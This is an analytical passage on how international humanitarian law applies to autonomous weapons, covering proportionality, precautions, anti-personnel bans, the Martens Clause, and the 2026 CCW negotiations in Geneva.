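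A ceiling on expected civilian deaths that is right at activation can become wrong within hours. Suppose enemy tanks are attacking a bridge at 6 am, and the defending troops need to hold it until they have crossed. Their commander judges that three expected civilian deaths per tank would not be excessive, sets the ceiling at three and activates the weapon for eight hours. By noon the troops have crossed and destroyed the bridge, and the tanks have halted in a village. The weapon finds a tank beside a house, correctly estimates that a strike would kill two civilians, and fires because two is below the ceiling. The tank no longer threatens the crossing, and a commander judging the attack at noon might have accepted no civilian deaths.

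In this example, the weapon's sensors and casualty estimate are sound, but the ceiling still reflects the value of stopping the tanks at 6 am. Schmitt's adjustment for direction would not help because the tank is stationary. An operator with a working data link could lower the ceiling. Without a link, the commander would need to activate the weapon for a shorter time or set a ceiling low enough for the least valuable strike the weapon might make.

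Whether the commander broke the law depends on what was foreseeable at 6 am. In Schmitt's example, an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but causes fifteen has acted lawfully if five would not have been excessive. A sudden enemy collapse might excuse the commander for the same reason, but a plan to destroy the bridge by noon would not, because the commander knew that the tanks would soon matter less.

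The ICRC's requirement that every possible strike be proportionate implies that a preset ceiling on civilian harm must remain suitable for as long as the weapon operates, though the ICRC does not discuss such ceilings directly. It also wants to limit the number of strikes and the duration and area of operation, and to restrict these weapons to places without civilians. The last restriction would remove most of the proportionality problem, because there would be little civilian harm to weigh.

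### Counting several strikes together

Several states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, say that military advantage should be judged from an attack "as a whole" and not from isolated parts. This could make a weapon's strikes easier to justify. Destroying one radar may achieve little if nine others still cover the same airspace, but destroying all ten could let aircraft through.

The ICRC accepts this reasoning when the strikes serve a single concerted attack with definite limits. Its example is loitering munitions launched against radars as part of an attack on the enemy's air defence system. The attacker may assess what each strike contributes to the wider attack. If the strikes are not connected in this way, the attacker must judge the advantage of each one separately.

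Strikes therefore cannot be weighed together for proportionality just because they occur during the same activation. If a weapon spends a week hunting isolated trucks, destroying a valuable ammunition truck on Monday does not justify civilian deaths in an unrelated strike on Friday. Otherwise, a long activation would make excessive harm easier to excuse.

### Checking targets and choosing weapons

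A precaution under Article 57 is feasible if it is practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. Schmitt says that, to verify a target, attackers must make full use of the weapon's sensors and of outside sources that would improve identification. They might have to send a reconnaissance drone first to locate enemy forces. This would not be feasible if the risk to the drone were out of proportion to the improvement in identification, or if commanders needed the drone more urgently elsewhere.

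Attackers also have to understand what could confuse the weapon. The ICRC compares this to knowing whether a guided bomb uses GPS or a laser, since false GPS signals affect one and smoke affects the other. Users of an autonomous weapon need to know how darkness, weather or enemy decoys affect its sensors. They must gather up-to-date information until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Relying on a built-in safety feature alone does not fulfil these duties.

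The duty to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm may restrict autonomous weapons more than any other precaution. Schmitt calls it the key to the controversy. He says the law forbids using an autonomous weapon if one under human control would cause less civilian harm without reducing the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. The ICRC agrees that the rule may require attackers to use a different weapon, particularly one that lets a person intervene before the strike. When choosing between autonomous weapons, attackers may have to prefer the one they can switch off quickly.

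The two sides differ more about how often a suitable alternative will exist. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, point out that an enemy can jam the link to a remotely controlled weapon, and that future combat may be too fast for human operators. A human-controlled weapon might then not be a feasible alternative. The ICRC replies that an autonomous weapon's speed does not excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. Jamming is a better justification than speed alone, because it may leave the attacker without another effective weapon.

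The rule may also favour an autonomous weapon. Schmitt suggests that such a weapon might have better sensors than a crewed system, carry non-lethal weapons or make better decisions in very dangerous conditions. If so, a ban would leave attackers with lawful weapons that harm more civilians. This is a good argument against banning a weapon that has been shown to perform better, but it does not establish that such a weapon exists.

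### Warnings and calling off an attack

Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Users of an autonomous weapon who do not know exactly where it will strike may be able to warn a whole district but not specifically the people beside the eventual target. If the weapon could strike at any time in the next two days, residents may have to leave their homes for the entire period. The ICRC says the rules may require attackers to use a different weapon if that would make an effective warning possible.

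The duty to call off an unlawful attack has little practical effect if nobody can see what the weapon is doing or communicate with it. In the bridge example, the commander might realize at noon that the tanks no longer mattered but have no way to stop the strike.

The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time. If they cannot, it wants a mechanism that destroys or neutralizes the weapon, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. A timer would limit how long a weapon could cause harm based on an outdated judgement, but it could not detect that a particular strike had become unlawful.

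### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

The inquiry into the USS Vincennes's downing of an airliner, one of Schmitt's two examples of human error, found that stress and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. It described "scenario fulfillment", in which people fit the evidence to what they already expect. A machine would not feel stress, but it could still have shot down the airliner if its target profile covered any aircraft that approached the ship and did not answer warnings. This case and Schmitt's other example, the 1994 helicopter shootdown, are both well-known failures, so they do not show how often crews correctly held their fire.

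In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller drew on research into human bias to argue that removing human control promised less unnecessary death and destruction in war. Schwarz and Renic replied in 2025 that he was comparing real soldiers with idealized machines. They argued that AI systems often learn from limited or unsuitable data, and that small differences between training and the battlefield can cause serious errors.

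They also examined two of Heller's figures for machine recognition. One, an accuracy of 94.78%, came from material by the company Malong Technologies, which Heller cited to support a claim he took from Winter. The other, nearly 95%, came from a promotional video for a scanner that detects concealed weapons in places like shopping malls. Neither figure is good evidence of how well machines recognize targets in war. As the truck example shows, even a genuine 95% detection rate would be of little use unless the rate of false alarms and the number of civilians present were also known.

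Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that soldiers also have biases and meet situations for which nobody trained them. Machines can train in more situations than soldiers can, and armies cannot safely reproduce in training the fear of death that distorts soldiers' decisions. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular situation only if it proves that the weapon can comply with IHL at least as well as soldiers could. He thinks autonomous weapons may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

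Schwarz and Renic also argue that killing requires human judgement and responsibility, and that machines cannot understand the value of a life. Better performance would not remove this objection. Heller thinks it ethically wrong to reject a weapon on this ground if it would reduce civilian deaths and unnecessary suffering. Another critic, Bo, doubts that machines can be compared with humans without reliable statistics on human targeting errors. Heller points to psychological studies and data on shooting accuracy, but shooting accuracy does not measure how well people choose targets.

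Heller's comparison helps in choosing between weapons, but it cannot replace the legal rules. Using a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier may still be unlawful if a remotely operated drone would achieve the same result with less harm. A machine that is worse than a soldier at recognizing civilians may be lawful to use where there are none. A state relying on better machine performance would need to compare the actual alternatives in the intended setting, including their false alarms and the civilian harm they would cause.

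## Attacks on people and the proposals for new bans

The ICRC (2021) published its proposals for a treaty in May of that year. It recommended that states:

- ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which target people directly
- restrict all other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area, scale and situation of use, and require human supervision with the means to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

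The ICRC's October 2025 position paper keeps these recommendations and adds detailed legal reasoning for them. A revised version, dated December 2025, adds a summary and makes editorial changes.

If the ICRC is right that opaque weapons are indiscriminate by nature, banning unpredictable weapons would largely restate existing law. The anti-personnel ban would go further, because it would cover even weapons whose behaviour their users understand well. But a munition that targets tanks would remain legal, subject to the restrictions, even though it may kill the crew.

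### How people gain and lose protection

A tank usually remains a military objective for hours or days, but a person's legal status can change within seconds. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so may depend on their intentions. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if he wants them for personal gain, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is taking them to help the other side. A sensor could record the same movements in both cases. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

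Combatants who surrender become *hors de combat*, but the law has no single agreed sign of surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The law also protects wounded soldiers, whether they lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain or move towards the enemy line to get medical care, though software might mistake that movement for an advance.

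A rifleman can watch for such signs before each shot, but a person who activates an autonomous weapon does not yet know whom it will strike. The weapon must therefore recognize the signs itself unless a supervisor is watching closely enough to stop it. The ICRC argues that no general target profile is likely to cover all of them. It also claims that these weapons cannot reliably interpret ambiguous gestures, but for this it cites a 2015 article, Robert Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, and no tests of actual systems. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, so the claim needs newer evidence. Better vision would help less with the thief at the military base, whose motive a human observer may also be unable to see.

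Soldiers also attack people they cannot see. Schmitt notes that attacks beyond visual range are common and that nobody seriously argues that the weapons themselves are unlawful. His example is an air-to-air missile, but artillery is a closer comparison. A shell fired at an occupied trench may kill a soldier who has just raised his hands. The gun crew has not necessarily broken the law, because Article 41 of the Protocol protects people whom the attacker recognizes, or in the circumstances should recognize, as *hors de combat*.

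A state might use the same wording to defend an autonomous weapon, arguing that nobody was there to recognize the surrender. This defence would be weak if the state could feasibly have used a weapon that let someone look, because the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon. The comparison with artillery also works better for fire directed at a position than for a drone that picks out one soldier. If each strike is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, the drone's user has attacked that particular soldier.

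### Denial of quarter

Article 40 of the Protocol prohibits denial of quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. The ICRC argues that using anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognize a clear surrender or a helpless enemy may break this rule, depending on the circumstances. The risk is greatest when armed forces use the weapons in swarms or otherwise in large numbers, because they can then expect many strikes on people who are out of the fight.

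Suppose a commander sends 200 small drones against a trench, each programmed to strike any person it finds there. The first wave wounds most of the defenders and the rest put up their hands, but the drones keep striking until nobody is moving. The commander never ordered that there be no survivors, but could foresee that the drones would leave none. The case against the commander would be much weaker if a single drone misread one gesture, since Article 40 concerns the basis on which a force fights, not every mistaken killing. A commander who monitors the swarm and can recall it when the defenders surrender would also have a much better defence.

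Hitoshi Nasu, a legal scholar whom the ICRC cites, makes a stronger claim than the ICRC does. He argues that deploying lethal autonomous weapons that cannot identify and spare victims of war would be contrary to the ban on denying quarter. His claim is too strong if the commander can spare them in another way, such as through close supervision.

### Whether anti-personnel weapons could ever comply

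The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. It is judging how often lawful use would be possible, without quite saying that these weapons can never comply with the law.

According to Schmitt, an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities must be able to distinguish civilians from combatants. This is difficult where fighters wear no uniform, and a weapon that did it perfectly could still unlawfully shoot a soldier with his hands up. Schmitt also expected developers to produce software that recognizes specific individuals, so that a weapon could hunt a particular enemy commander. Such software might establish that the commander was a combatant, but not whether he was already wounded or surrendering.

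Using the weapon away from civilians would remove the first problem but not the second. Even so, some uses could be lawful. Suppose soldiers are defending a base against an assault across open ground, and no civilians remain in the area. They activate a gun that shoots only at people who are firing at the base. They watch through a camera, can stop the gun at once, and leave it on for ten minutes. An attacker who is still firing has not surrendered, and a civilian who joins the assault loses protection while taking part. The gun might hit someone who had just dropped his rifle, but a human defender might do the same.

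This example shows that compliance is possible, but it depends on a narrow target profile, a short activation and close supervision. A drone that searches a town all day for people carrying rifles would have none of these. The legal argument therefore rules out many likely uses of anti-personnel weapons but does not establish that every use is unlawful. US policy in 2012 was similarly cautious about such weapons. It exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior approval unless they selected people as targets.

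### The ethical objection and the Martens Clause

A ban on all anti-personnel autonomous weapons needs further justification, which the ICRC finds partly in ethics. Its 2025 paper leaves the ethical arguments outside its scope but gives ethical unacceptability as one of two reasons for the ban. A 2018 ICRC report discussed the loss of human agency in decisions to use force, the diffusion of moral responsibility and the loss of human dignity, and concluded that these concerns might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons. These concerns would remain even if a weapon never mistook a surrendering soldier for an attacker.

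The ethical argument may extend beyond weapons that target people directly. In a 2020 study, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute acknowledged that similar concerns could arise over crewed aircraft, vehicles and occupied buildings. The ICRC's proposed ban would allow attacks on such targets if they were military objectives by nature and the other restrictions were met.

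Schmitt disputes the claim that nobody would be responsible for what an autonomous weapon did. He argues that whoever programmed it to commit war crimes would be accountable, as would a commander who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing. This answers the claim for deliberate crimes and careless command, but less well for cases in which everyone acted reasonably and the weapon still killed a prisoner. Accidents with ordinary weapons raise the same difficulty.

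Ethical concerns are most likely to acquire legal force through the Martens Clause, which applies to cases that treaties do not cover. The clause refers to the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience." The International Court of Justice regards it as customary law and has called it an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology. Supporters of a ban can point out that no treaty deals with autonomous weapons by name.

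Schmitt sees the Martens Clause only as a fallback. He points to Additional Protocol I, the treaties on incendiary weapons, mines and cluster munitions, and the growth of customary law since 1899. He considers it very unlikely that a new weapon would satisfy all of these and still be unlawful under the clause alone.

Schmitt's reading fits the wording better, because the Protocol's rules on attacks apply to any weapon, whether or not a treaty names it. Public conscience is also hard to measure. Many governments' support for a new treaty might be evidence of it, but it might equally mean that they think existing law contains no such ban.

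### Whether a treaty would add anything

Schmitt objected to Human Rights Watch's call to ban all fully autonomous weapons. The ICRC's proposals are narrower and would leave many missile defences and radar-hunting munitions in service. Schmitt's claim that a ban was premature is also less convincing now. In 2013 he reported that the United States had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons beyond supervised systems for local defence. Weapons have since reportedly selected their own targets in Libya and Ukraine, although some of these reports are unconfirmed.

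Schmitt's argument that weapons unable to comply are already unlawful does not depend on the date. The ICRC replies that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law. Schmitt and the ICRC also disagree about whether a weapon must be lawfully usable in every expected setting or only in one. A treaty could settle such points for its parties. The ICRC also doubted that voluntary principles would be precise enough to stop states from developing weapons that others consider illegal. It expressed this doubt in *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the CCW's experts whose contents suggest that it dates from 2022.

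A treaty would bring this clarity only if its wording resolved the disagreements. Governments that read the current rules differently may agree only on a text vague enough to support both readings.

Schmitt's strongest objection to an anti-personnel ban is that it could lead to more civilian deaths. In Wood's example of an enemy command centre in a city, an autonomous drone with a gun would kill fewer civilians than a guided bomb. The ICRC's treaty would ban the drone but allow the bomb, if the attack was otherwise lawful. A remotely operated drone might avoid the problem, but not if the enemy had jammed its link. But permitting anti-personnel weapons for such cases would also make them available to commanders who use them carelessly. Neither Schmitt nor the ICRC offers combat data showing which effect is larger.

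### Landmines and blinding lasers

The ICRC cites earlier treaties, especially those on mines, to support its proposals. In 1907 states agreed rules for automatic contact mines at sea, including a requirement that some become harmless once their users lose control of them. The CCW's 1980 protocol restricted landmines, and a stricter version in 1996 added requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines could remain active. Most states decided this was not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997. Mines designed to be triggered only by vehicles remained legal.

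This history supports the ICRC's case by showing that states can ban the version of a weapon that targets people while keeping the version that targets objects. It also provides evidence of what can happen when a weapon strikes whoever triggers it, which counters the objection that there is too little evidence of harm to justify new rules. But this evidence is most relevant to weapons with crude target profiles, because a more capable weapon may be able to distinguish a soldier from a child, which a mine normally cannot.

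The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions covers weapons that scatter smaller explosives over an area. Its definition excludes certain munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. The ICRC cites this exclusion as an example of limits on scale and targets. The exclusion also shows that states have treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a reason to permit it, at least when the target is an object.

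The ICRC cites blinding lasers as an example of an early ban. In 1995 a CCW protocol prohibited lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before armed forces had fielded them. The ICRC argues that such bans work best because no army has to give up a weapon it already relies on. It says military powers have hampered efforts to eliminate anti-personnel mines because they are reluctant to give up the mines before their adversaries do.

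Autonomy is harder to isolate than a blinding laser because the same drone can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its orders, so inspectors might not be able to tell from the hardware whether a state was complying with a ban. The time for an early ban may also be running out. The ICRC says armed forces currently use autonomous weapons against objects and not people, but the unconfirmed reports from Chasiv Yar describe autonomous attacks on people.

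### The negotiations in Geneva

In 2023 the CCW's parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as of that December, provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70.

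The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair later told a UN preparatory meeting. The report gave states an agreed description of these weapons, which they had long lacked, but no binding rules. The United States and Russia had weakened the text on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The two delegations secured the removal of requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users take account of ethics, and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. Each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

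These deletions affected both predictability, on which the ICRC's first proposed ban depends, and human control. They do not prove that either government considers unpredictable weapons lawful. The Pentagon's 2023 directive contains provisions similar to several of those deleted, although it was under revision at the time. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

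Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting those negotiations at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. Partway through the week, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal.

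*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Delegates began with a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft suggested that the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". This brought it close to Schmitt's view that existing law is largely sufficient. At about two on Saturday morning the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", saying its delegation had no instructions to agree to negotiations. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates said in the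 corridors.

The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) confirms that on 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude negotiations on binding rules by 2026. The United States also opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Swiss reporting reposted in Ziegler (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel as another opponent. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, nevertheless called the mandate to begin drafting an instrument a significant step forward.

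The new mandate allows a binding protocol but does not require one, and either Russia or the United States could still block one. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. The ban on anti-personnel mines is a precedent for a separate treaty, but such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.
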